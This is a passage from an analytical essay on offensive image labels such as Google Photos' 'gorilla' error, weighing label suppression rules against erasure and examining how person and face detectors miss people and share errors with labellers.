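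Whether this is a good argument for removal depends on whether the aim is to protect the company or the people it mislabels. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, speculated to the Times that Google and Apple might by then have been able to tell primates from people, but didn't want to risk their reputations on it. A company concerned mainly with bad press will delete a label sooner than one concerned with how many people it insults. For those people, the fall from 500 to 5 is an improvement even if the remaining five make the news.

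Removing a label also hides how well the labeller works, a harm the formula leaves out. Google said that it had improved its technology and diversified its images, but users couldn't judge this because the label never came back. Removing the label from Photos also didn't prevent the same kind of error in another Google product. According to a person who worked at Google at the time, its Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing years after the Photos incident, and Google rushed to fix the problem before release. Ordóñez asked how anyone can trust such software in other settings if its makers don't solve the problem.

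### Searching for primates in 2026

Both apps have changed their search since the Times tested them. In September 2024, Google began offering some users Ask Photos, a conversational search based on its Gemini models. In June 2025 it added the older keyword search to Ask Photos so that simple searches like "dogs" would return more photos faster. Many users disliked the result, and in March 2026 Google promised a switch to bring back the classic search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). Apple announced in June 2026 that it had rebuilt the search index behind Photos, Mail and Spotlight, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rebuilds Search Infrastructure Across Platforms* (2026).

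Nobody seems to have published a test of primate searches in either app since these changes, so it is unknown whether either can find a gorilla in 2026. The closest thing to evidence is in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026), which mentions users' complaints that Ask Photos often struggles with simple tasks such as finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The old block could be the cause, or Ask Photos could struggle with many kinds of searches.

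Google Photos still seems to block some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes an August 2026 report from a user whose searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" found nothing in Ask Photos or in classic search, while "hemp" brought up the expected pictures. The app can evidently find the photographs, so the block appears to act on the words people type. Such a block would stop a search for "gorilla" from returning a portrait, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the portrait from turning up when someone asks which animals they saw on their trip, the kind of question Ask Photos is meant to answer.

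### What a missing label costs

The rule B/(B + C) gives a withheld label a value of zero, as if nobody were worse off without it. That is about right for "gorilla" but wrong for labels like "menorah", which refer to people's identities and traditions.

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* calls the failure to apply such labels erasure, and argues that it implies the group's members aren't worthy of recognition. In one of its examples, a system tags a photograph of women marching for the vote as "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are correct but leave out what the picture is about. Removing a group's labels prevents insulting misuse of them but can also erase the group, so engineers can't always avoid both harms.

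The decision rule can take this into account. Let E be the cost of withholding a correct label, on top of the lost benefit B. Showing the label is then better when

q < (B + E) / (B + E + C)

If E is nine times B, and C is still a million times B, the limit rises from one in a million to about ten in a million. Engineers should then accept more risk of a harmful error before withholding the label.

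A conditional rule can also remove correct labels mainly from pictures of people, where the loss does the most harm. If "Torah" is on the list of suppressed labels, a photograph of a congregation reading a scroll loses the label, while a photograph of a scroll in a museum case keeps it. Removing the label unconditionally would at least treat the two pictures alike.

Some groups may also lose more correct labels than others. When the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* gives this as an example of how a system meant to screen out bad images can erase people. Similarly, a trigger detector that produces more false alarms on one group's pictures would suppress more correct labels on those pictures.

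However, the same paper treats an insulting label as a harm to the standing of everyone in the group, including those who never see the picture. C is therefore well above the distress of the person in the photograph, and a company can't estimate it by counting complaints.

Whether stopping harmful labels is worth losing correct ones depends on who uses the labels. The paper suggests that developers who serve blind users might tolerate more wrong tags than a social media platform would. A correct label is worth more to a blind person, who may have no other description to go on, than to a sighted person, who can scroll through the photographs if a label is missing.

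But a wrong label can also do more harm to a blind person, as Facebook's interviews with blind users showed. If the value of a correct label and the damage from a harmful one both rise tenfold, the limit does not change. The argument for showing blind users more labels therefore holds only if the harm from a missing label rises faster than the harm from a wrong one, which is more plausible for "Torah" than for "gorilla".

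## How person and face detectors miss people

The miss rates used so far, such as 1% and 10%, are invented. Researchers have measured real ones, mostly for self-driving cars and face recognition. Their results range from under 2% to over 90%, depending on the detector, the lighting and the people in the picture.

A trigger detector can fail to fire for three reasons. It may have been built to find something else, such as faces when the photograph shows only a hand. It may be weak in conditions known to be hard, such as darkness. Or it may fail for a reason nobody has thought to test. Engineers can address the first by choosing a different trigger and the second by training the detector on more dark photographs, but they can't fix the third until they notice it.

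### A hand without a face

In the spring of 2020, the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch tested Google's Vision service on pictures of hand-held thermometers. Kayser-Bril reported in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* that the service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". In a second test, the service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", but labelled the same picture "monocular" when the hand had a salmon-coloured overlay.

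If Google had withheld "gun" whenever a face detector found a face, the label would still have appeared on the second picture, which Kayser-Bril describes as a hand. The detector would have been correct to find no face there. The article doesn't mention whether the people's faces were visible in the first pair, so the rule may or may not have withheld the label in that case.

A person detector might have detected the hand, depending on whether annotators had drawn boxes around stray hands in its training images. But the presence of a person is a poor reason to suppress the label "gun" or "tennis racket", because pictures of these objects usually show somebody holding them.

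Google adjusted its confidence scores instead, and by 6 April the service no longer returned "gun" for the picture. Tracy Frey, a director at Google, apologised but said the company had found such errors across a range of skin tones and "no evidence of systemic bias". Agathe Balayn, who was researching bias at Delft University of Technology, tested several more images and also thought the tool might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. A handful of pictures is too few to tell. The cause matters little for the choice of trigger, though, because "gun" is a harmful label for a picture of a Black person's hand either way.

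Hands are only one of the cases that a trigger can leave out. The table lists some others, using "gorilla" as the wrong label.

| Photograph | Is there a face? | Is there a body? | Would "gorilla" insult someone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A friend walking away from the camera | no | yes | yes |
| A friend's reflection in a dark window | a faint one | only a reflection | yes |
| A concert poster with a singer's portrait | a printed one | no | yes |
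| A bronze statue of a civil rights leader | a metal one | no | yes |
| Someone in a gorilla costume | no | yes, inside the costume | probably not |

A face detector that finds no face in a photograph of a friend walking away is correct, and an ordinary face detection test would not count this as a mistake. Whether missing a poster or statue counts as a mistake depends on what the test's designers told annotators to count as a person. A person in a costume causes the opposite problem, because a perfect person detector would detect the wearer and the rule would then remove a label that the photograph's owner might well search for.

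Drawings raise the same question as posters. Kayser-Bril mentions that Facebook refused to let an Instagram user in Brazil advertise a picture because it supposedly contained weapons. The picture was a drawing of a boy and the racing driver Lewis Hamilton, both with dark skin. To make a rule cover such pictures, an engineer has to train the detector on drawings, and it will then fire on cartoons as well.

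It also matters which label the rule checks for. The portraits in *Person, Human, Neither* came from the Chicago Face Database, where everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression, so they are about as easy to recognize as portraits get. With Google's tagger, a rule that required "person" or "human" would have missed 492 of the 597 people, compared with only 11 for a rule that required "face".

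With Microsoft's tagger, by contrast, "person" was the better trigger, since the tagger applied it to all 597 portraits and "face" to only 57. Amazon's tagger applied both labels to every portrait. These are general labellers rather than dedicated detectors, and the companies have probably changed them since. But an engineer who picks a trigger by its name, without testing it, could still pick one that rarely fires.

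### Why average precision says little about misses

Papers on detectors usually report average precision rather than a miss rate. To calculate it, a tester takes all the boxes that a detector draws on a set of test images and sorts them by score, highest first. After each box, the tester works out two fractions:

precision = correct boxes so far / all boxes so far

recall = people found so far / all people in the images

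Recall, which is one minus the miss rate, rises as the tester goes down the ranked list of detections, while precision tends to fall as false alarms accumulate. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall. It reaches 100% if the detector finds everyone and ranks every real person above every false alarm.

Average precision depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one detector gives four people scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and gives a mannequin 0.3. A second detector halves every score, giving 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.15. Both rank all four people above the mannequin, so both have an average precision of 100%. But with a threshold of 0.5, the first detector would find all four people and the second would find none. An engineer could fix this by lowering the threshold to 0.25, but couldn't tell from the average precision that it needed changing.

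Average precision also depends on how tightly the boxes fit. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) ran eight detectors on street photographs in which they had classified pedestrians' skin as lighter or darker. When a box needed an intersection over union of at least 0.75 with the true box to count as correct, average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it was 92.0% and 91.4%.

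This suggests that the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew looser boxes around the darker-skinned pedestrians. The small gap is the relevant one for a rule that removes a label from the whole image, because that rule depends only on whether the detector finds somebody. The large gap might make a rule that compares boxes less reliable. Both gaps are uncertain, since this part of the test included only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a single model's figure for the darker-skinned group could be off by 17 percentage points.

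Even an accurate miss rate is usually measured per person, while a whole-image rule suppresses the label if the detector finds anyone in the photograph. If a detector missed each person independently 10% of the time, it would miss everyone in a photograph of three people only once in 1,000 times. But three people in the same dark room are likely to be hard to detect together, and a person photographed alone would still be missed 10% of the time.

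### Children, darkness and hidden bodies

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images, counting a pedestrian as found if a detector's box had an intersection over union above 0.5 with the true one. On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of adults and 43.89% of children. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the two best, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found that detectors were clearly worse on children.

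Darkness made things worse for everyone. These are the average miss rates by day and by night:

| Pedestrians | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 17.3% | 36.6% |

The night figure for children is rough because only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children, and only 68 of those were in the one dataset shot entirely at night. The gap between women and men appeared only at night, when it was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors.

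Li and colleagues think the detectors may miss children because children take up less of the picture. If so, the 44% is probably too high for family photographs, where a child blowing out birthday candles may fill half the frame. It may be more accurate for photographs of a child far away on a beach.

Face detectors have trouble with poor light too. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested commercial detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and three academic ones. They damaged 66,662 photographs in 15 ways, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, each at five levels of severity, which produced about 5 million images. The damage changed the detectors' output more for people who were older, darker-skinned, masculine-presenting or dimly lit, and the commercial detectors were generally no less biased than the academic ones.

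Lighting seems to matter more than skin tone. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), which Dooley's group later incorporated into this paper, used a regression to estimate that the odds of an error were about 2.08 times as high for dimly lit people and 1.10 times as high for darker-skinned people.

None of this gives a miss rate. Dooley and colleagues used average precision and treated each detector's output on the undamaged photograph as the right answer, so a face missed in both the original and the blurred copy counted as perfect agreement. The study therefore measures how easily damage changes the output, which is useful to know for blurry phone pictures, but it leaves out people the detectors never found in the original photographs.

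Posture and contact with other people also affect detection. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduces FHIBE, a test set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people who consented to this use and described their own posture and activity. Errors in person detection were linked to lying down, hugging and having parts of the body out of view. The face detector RetinaFace did worse on people with no visible hair, who were often bald men. All of these cases are common in photo libraries, so they would often affect a rule that relies on a detector.

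Wheelchair users are harder to study. It is reasonable to expect detectors to miss them more often, because a chair hides part of the body and a seated posture differs from a pedestrian's. Xiang and colleagues asked participants about disabilities but left the answers out of the public FHIBE dataset because they are sensitive. Outsiders who test a detector on FHIBE therefore can't calculate a separate miss rate for disabled people.

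*Melange* (2026) tested whether seven vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, could recognize particular traits in synthetic scenes. The questions included "Is there a wealthy-looking person?" Accuracy on questions of this form was between 92% and 95%, depending on the model. By trait, it averaged 98.7% for age and 90.7% for disability.

A model can fail to recognise a disability without overlooking the person, so these numbers don't show how often such models miss people. They are more relevant to a rule triggered by a trait, such as one that fires when there is a child in the picture. That rule relies on a judgement of age, and a score of 98.7% on clean synthetic images means a little over one error in 100.

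### Does skin tone matter?

The people in the Google and thermometer cases had dark skin. A detector that missed darker-skinned people more often would fail the people who most need the rule. Measurements are inconsistent on whether detectors do this, more so for bodies than for faces.

*FACET* (2023), a test set with 32,000 images of 50,000 people, found a small gap in detecting whole bodies. Annotators matched each person's skin to a ten-step scale. Faster R-CNN found 98.4% of the people with the lightest skin and 96.5% of those with the darkest, so it missed people in the darkest group more than twice as often (3.5% against 1.6%). The test counted every box the detector proposed for a person, not only those above a threshold, so a rule with a threshold of 0.5 would probably miss more people in both groups.

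Li and colleagues found no such gap. They had skin-tone labels for 3,513 pedestrians from the driving dataset that Wilson and colleagues had used, and the average miss rates for lighter and darker skin were within half a percentage point of each other. Three of the eight detectors had significantly higher miss rates for lighter skin, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Person detectors were more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE but for lighter-skinned people on FACET. Xiang and colleagues offer a likely explanation, which is that the gaps may come mostly from how people stand and how much of them is hidden in each collection. When they kept only the FHIBE photographs in which most of the body was visible, Faster R-CNN showed no significant difference by skin tone.

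Wang and colleagues measured how often the captioner VinVL failed to mention people in COCO photographs, and compared the rates for people with darker and lighter skin. The rates differed by 1.13 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.57, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. For the labels that VinVL produces before it writes the caption, the difference was 0.22 points, with a margin of 0.67. These results are decent evidence against a large gap, but the caption data would also fit a real gap of up to 2.7 points. The label result is more relevant to a trigger, because a caption can leave out a person whom the vision model detected.

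The results for faces are less reassuring. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled the faces in 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and trained the detector YOLOv5 on them. They also trained three versions that each left out one group (Asian, Black or Indian faces). These three versions missed 13.5% to 16.5% of Black faces and 8% to 11% of the others. The version trained without Black faces missed the most Black faces. The test images were matched for difficulty across the groups, so blurrier photographs of Black people are an unlikely explanation. However, a single annotator assigned all the ethnicity labels.

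The table shows three sets of miss rates, which can be compared within a row but not between rows because the images and detectors differ.

| Test | What it detected | Lighter-skinned or white | Darker-skinned or Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *FACET*, lightest and darkest skin | bodies | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Li and colleagues, average of eight detectors | bodies | 30.2% | 29.7% |
| Moussi and colleagues, three versions of one detector | faces | 10.0–10.6% | 13.5–16.5% |

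Commercial taggers also show signs of a problem with faces. In *Person, Human, Neither*, Google's tagger gave no "face", "person" or "human" tag to ten of the 597 portraits. All ten showed Black people, nine of them women, although Black people made up a third of the collection. If skin tone were unrelated to the missing tags, the chance that all ten portraits would show Black people would be less than one in 50,000.

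Face detectors don't all have the same weakness. Xiang and colleagues found that RetinaFace did worst on a group of men with African ancestry, while MTCNN, another face detector, did best on a group of women with African ancestry. Still, an engineer mainly worried about insulting Black users has some reason to apply the rule when a detector finds a whole body rather than a face, or when it finds either one.

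Several of these tests exclude the hardest pictures, partly because annotators can't judge the skin tone of someone they can barely see. Wilson and colleagues used only pedestrians whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, and Li and colleagues required people to be at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. Moussi and colleagues excluded any image with a tiny, very blurred or heavily hidden face. Wang and colleagues kept only photographs in which people filled more than a tenth of the frame. Real photo libraries contain many pictures of the kinds these tests exclude, and the same detectors would probably miss more people in them. These tests don't show whether the gap between groups would be wider or narrower on those pictures.

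The detectors are also older than the papers. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and YOLOv5 from 2020, so a company building a rule today could use a better one. Automatic braking in cars gives a rough idea of the progress. The American motoring organisation AAA found that these systems avoided none of its test pedestrians at night in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

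### Failures nobody listed

AAA also dressed its test pedestrians in the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance workers wear. At night, some cars got better at avoiding them, but in other tests the system lost track of them completely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, tested three 2023 models from Honda, Mazda and Subaru and found that reflective strips can make some vehicles' emergency braking less effective, according to Automotive Dive. These tests cover the whole braking system, so the fault may not always lie in the part that detects people. Few engineers would have expected reflective clothing to make people harder to detect, since it is meant to make them easier to see.

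Nobody can write a complete list of the conditions that cause failures like this. A tester can measure how well a detector finds people in darkness, at a distance and behind obstacles, but a detector that passes every test may still fail in a condition that nobody tested. Once somebody discovers the problem with reflective strips, engineers can add pictures of them to the training set, but they still won't know what condition will cause the next failure.

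Detectors miss people partly because they learn whatever patterns separate the training pictures, including ones that no engineer intended. Kayser-Bril reports that image-labelling software has labelled dogs in snow as wolves and cows on a beach as dogs. A person detector could similarly come to depend on pavements or the outline of shoulders, and its makers would find out only when somebody tried a picture without them.

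Known conditions also combine in more ways than anyone can test. FHIBE records 16 body postures, 2 head positions, 6 kinds of lighting, 7 kinds of weather, 16 types of scene, 3 camera positions and 5 camera distances, but has no entry for reflective strips. The recorded conditions make 322,560 combinations, about 31 for every photograph in the dataset. Some are impossible, and many are probably harmless. But a detector that finds people lying down and people in dim light might still miss someone lying down in dim light.

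Detectors sometimes miss people even when nothing about the image makes detection difficult. In *Person, Human, Neither*, the tagger from another company, Clarifai, applied the tag "no person" to two of the plain studio portraits, both of Black people. It also tagged both portraits "face".

A tester can estimate the overall miss rate, m, without a list of what to look for, because misses will turn up in a random sample of the service's own photographs whatever their cause. By the same arithmetic as for harmful labels, if the detector has no misses in 3,000 photographs of people, the tester can be 95% confident that m is below 0.1%. The estimate applies only to the kinds of photographs in the sample, so it wouldn't cover a new face-distorting camera filter that became popular a month later.

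## Why the detector misses the images that the labeller gets wrong

If a detector misses the person in 40% of the 500 photographs that would get a harmful label each day, users see 200 harmful labels a day. This can happen even if the detector misses only 1% of all photographs of people. Applying that 1% to the 500 photographs would give an estimate of just 5 harmful labels a day.

The relevant miss rate is therefore m_h, the rate on those photographs, rather than the overall rate, m. There are several reasons to expect m_h to be well above m, although nobody seems to have published a measurement of it for a real product.

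### How one photograph defeats both models

The most obvious reason is that some photographs are hard for both models, even if the models have nothing in common. In a dark room, little light from a person's face reaches the camera, so the pixels contain little information about the face. Google's Yonatan Zunger blamed the mistakes in Google Photos partly on lighting and obscured faces, and detectors also miss more people in the dark or behind obstacles.

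Image classifiers, which pick one category for each picture, tend to fail on the same pictures. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) compared classifiers with different designs and training methods on ImageNet's test images. All the models were right on 46.0% of the images and all were wrong on 11.5%. Mistakes in ImageNet's labels don't explain these shared failures. People could tell the two groups of images apart with 81.4% accuracy, so the difficulty is often visible in the picture. A person detector won't fail on nearly as many as 11.5% of images, because noticing a person is much easier than choosing among ImageNet's many categories. But the result suggests that using a model with a different design is not enough to avoid shared errors.

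The two models may also have learned from similar pictures. If engineers train both on web photographs that include few dark-skinned people, both will perform poorly on them, even in a sharp, well-lit portrait. Two former Google employees described such a gap in the labeller's training images. Face detectors trained without Black faces also miss more Black faces. Buying the detector from another company helps only if that company collected different pictures.

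Some labellers and detectors share part of a network. Most of the network's calculations turn the pixels into features, which are numbers that describe things like shapes and textures, and a small final part turns the features into scores. Engineers can save computing time by extracting the features once and using them in two final parts, one for the labels and one for "person". If a woman's portrait produces nearly the same features as a photograph of a gorilla, the labeller may mislabel her and the detector may miss her, because both use those features.

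The last cause is arithmetic. Some labellers turn their raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

probability of a label = e^(its raw score) / (the sum of e^(raw score) over all labels)

If the only labels are "gorilla", "person" and "tree", and a portrait gets raw scores of 4, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the raw score for "gorilla" rises to 5 and the others stay the same, the probability of "gorilla" rises to 0.87 and that of "person" falls to 0.12, although the evidence for a person hasn't changed.

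If a labeller's probabilities add up to 1, two labels can't both be above 0.5. A rule that uses the labeller's own "person" probability as its trigger, with both thresholds at 0.5, will therefore never suppress "gorilla", and m_h will be 100% however low m is. Engineers can avoid this by scoring each label separately. Google's ML Kit labeller evidently does so, since its seven scores for the stadium photograph add up to 4.57.

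Detectors that assign one class to each box have the same problem. A detector trained only to find people avoids it, because "gorilla" isn't one of its classes. However, it may mistake real gorillas for people more often, because "person" might be the closest class it has.

### "Cattle" and "person" in the same test

The closest published evidence comes from *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015), which introduced a tool for finding offensive or unfair patterns in software. They tried it on a ready-made image tagger with 200 tags, including "person". The tagger gave five labels to each of 1,405 ImageNet pictures of Black people and 1,243 of white people. The tool then used half the pictures to look for labels that differed by race and the other half, 1,324 pictures, to check them.

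| Label | Pictures of Black people | Pictures of white people | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart | 4% | 0% | 0.00003 |
| Drum | 4% | 0% | 0.0004 |
| Helmet | 8% | 3% | 0.002 |
| Cattle | 2% | 0% | 0.005 |
| Face powder | 1% | 10% | below 0.00001 |
| Person | 96% | 99% | 0.006 |
| Lipstick | 1% | 4% | 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the label had nothing to do with race. An eighth label, "maillot" (a swimsuit), also went more often to white people. None of the pictures labelled "cattle" showed a farm animal, and most or all of them were of Black people.

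The tagger therefore made both errors more often on pictures of Black people, but the published figures don't show whether it made them on the same pictures. About 700 of the 1,324 pictures showed Black people, so roughly 14 of those were tagged "cattle" and roughly 28 weren't tagged "person". The 28 could include all of the 14 or none of them, so if a rule had suppressed "cattle" whenever the tagger returned "person", m_h could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

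The difference between the groups is still enough to raise m_h a little. The tagger left out "person" on about 2.6% of the pictures across both groups. If all the "cattle" mistakes were on pictures of Black people, and the two errors were otherwise unrelated, m_h would be 4%.

It could easily be higher, because labels also compete for only five places. A wrong "cattle" takes one of them and can push "person" down to sixth. Tramèr and colleagues could have settled this by counting how many of the "cattle" pictures also had the label "person", but their tool tests one label at a time.

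### The covariance formula

The link between the two models' errors can be written as a formula. Let a(x) be the chance that the labeller puts a harmful label on photograph x, and b(x) the chance that the detector misses the person in it. If the two failures are unrelated once the photograph is fixed, the chance of both is a(x) × b(x). Averaging this over all photographs of people gives

chance that both fail = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

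The covariance is positive if the photographs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The average of a is h, the labeller's rate of harmful errors on photographs of people, and the average of b is m. Dividing by h gives the miss rate where it matters:

m_h = m + covariance / h

Because h is so small, even a tiny covariance greatly raises m_h. If h is one in a million and m is 1%, a covariance of 0.39 in a million raises m_h to 40%.

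This mathematics comes from research on critical software, such as flight controls. Engineers hoped to make such software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, assuming that the versions would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined the difficulty of an input as the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. They proved that the probability of two separately written programs both failing equals the variance of the difficulty plus the square of its average. Unless all the inputs that come up are equally difficult, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never speak to each other.

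*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended this to programs developed by different methods, which can be prone to fail on different inputs. The covariance then replaces the variance. This version suits a labeller and a detector better because engineers train them for different tasks.

The formula assumes that the two failures are independent on any given photograph. A shared feature extractor or competition between labels breaks this assumption, and m_h can then be higher than the formula's value. But *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows that the assumption isn't needed for two particular programs with fixed behaviour. Each one either fails on a given input or doesn't, so a and b are always 0 or 1.

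### A few hard photographs

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 99% of photographs of people are easy, and a detector misses the person in 0.1% of them. In the other 1%, which are hard, it misses half. Its overall miss rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599, or about 0.6%

Now run a second detector with the same miss rates, and suppose that the two fail independently on any given photograph. Multiplying the averages predicts that both will miss the same person in 0.00599 × 0.00599, or 0.0036%, of photographs. The true figure is

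0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Both detectors miss about 70 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Nearly all of these joint misses are on hard photographs. A miss by one detector is a strong sign that the photograph is hard, so the other also misses 42% of the time. Adding a third detector of the same kind only halves the rate at which all of them miss, to 0.125%.

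The same division into easy and hard photographs shows what happens when the labeller makes the other error. The table keeps the detector and the 500 would-be harmful labels a day fixed, and varies how many of those labels are on hard photographs.

| Share of the harmful labels on hard photographs | m_h | Harmful labels that remain per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (no link between the errors) | 0.6% | 3 |
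| 20% | 10% | 50 |
| 50% | 25% | 125 |
| 80% | 40% | 200 |
| 100% | 50% | 250 |

For m_h to reach 40%, the labeller has to be about 400 times as likely to make a harmful mistake on a hard photograph as on an easy one. The detector in the example has a similarly large gap, since it is 500 times as likely to miss someone in a hard photograph as in an easy one. Under the trade-off assumed earlier, the conditional rule stops being better than deleting the animal names once m_h reaches 7%, which happens here when only 14% of the harmful labels are on hard photographs.

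Improving the detector on easy photographs hardly helps. If it never missed anyone in them, m would fall from 0.6% to 0.5%, but in the 80% case m_h would stay at 40%. Halving the misses on hard photographs would halve m_h.

The covariance could also be negative. Perhaps the labeller mostly mistakes people for gorillas in close-ups, where no clothes or furniture help to identify a person, while face detectors work best on large faces. Then m_h would be lower than m. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation between two versions of a program in a real application. A negative correlation is more plausible between a labeller and a detector, which do different jobs, but an engineer would still have to measure it before relying on it.

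### Experiments with separately written programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

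The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. The excess was far too large to be chance, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

The students had made similar mistakes. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher did not cause them. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to prevent such failures.

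In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Even programs by different agents and in different languages failed on the same tests.

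The two teams disagree about the cause. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults they examined came from the specification, while Ron and colleagues traced most of the agents' errors to places where the same specification is ambiguous or especially hard. Image models have no written specification, but their training labels play a similar role. If the annotators for both the labeller and the detector didn't label people in mirrors or on posters, both models will tend to overlook them, and using a better network won't fix the problem.

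A second program may still be useful despite the results of both experiments. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Knight and Leveson wrote that separate versions can still be worth using, although they may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. They added that their result might not extend to other applications, but advised against using the method in systems where a failure could endanger lives until there was more evidence. By the same reasoning, the trigger detector in a conditional rule will probably stop some harmful labels, but nobody can calculate how many from m alone.

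### Do newer models share more of their errors?

Recent studies, mostly of language models, have found that AI models' errors overlap a lot. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random guessing would give 33%. On another leaderboard, it was 42%, against 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often on both leaderboards. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

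Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 language models. Their measure builds on error consistency, which researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people. It asks how much more often two models are right or wrong together than their accuracies alone would predict:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

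For example, if two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they agree on 90% instead, the error consistency is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Each model is then wrong on half of the questions the other gets wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were unrelated.

Error consistency can also compare a labeller with a detector, because it depends only on whether each model was right. The 60% that Kim and colleagues report is less relevant to m_h, because it is how often two models give the *same* wrong answer when both are wrong, while m_h depends on how often both are wrong.

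*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It tested three small models from different companies (GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku) on 17,056 questions about photographs. Each model answered every question three times and counted as wrong only if it failed all three times. In each pair of models, both failed on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. If the two models make equally many errors, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about half the time.

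When two models were both wrong, they failed in the same way 71% to 76% of the time, for example by miscounting or by failing to recognise an object. Hou and colleagues could predict many of the errors without running the models, using a small network trained on the photograph and the question alone. About 80% of the time, the network gave a higher risk score to a question the model would get wrong than to one it would get right. This is good evidence that difficulty depends largely on the input, as Eckhardt and Lee assumed.

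The result can't be used as an estimate of m_h. The questions were harder than whether a photograph shows a person, and all three models had the same task. Any question with a wrong official answer would also count as a shared error. But the result is a reason not to assume that m_h is close to m just because the labeller and the detector come from different companies.

If the trend in language models also holds for vision models, better models will make fewer errors but have more of the remaining ones in common. A better labeller would lower h, the number of harmful labels the detector has to catch, but the detector might catch a smaller share of them because most would be on hard photographs.

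### Why m_h is hard to measure

Testing m_h takes only a few hundred photographs, provided they are ones that the labeller would label harmfully. If the detector finds the person in all of 300 such photographs, the tester can be 95% confident that m_h is below 1%, because a detector with an m_h of 1% would pass only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

Finding the 300 cases is hard. If the labeller makes one harmful error per million photographs of people, the tester has to go through about 300 million photographs. Even a good detector may then fail the test, because if m_h is really 0.5%, the chance of getting through all 300 cases without a miss is only 22%. After one miss, the tester needs about 470 cases in total, with no further misses, to claim that m_h is below 1%.

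The tester needs only 42 cases without a miss to show that m_h is below 7%, the point where the conditional rule and deletion broke even. But for "gorilla" to be safe enough to display wherever the detector finds nobody, the detector had to miss fewer than one in 14,000 of the people mistaken for gorillas, and showing that would take about 42,000 cases without a miss.

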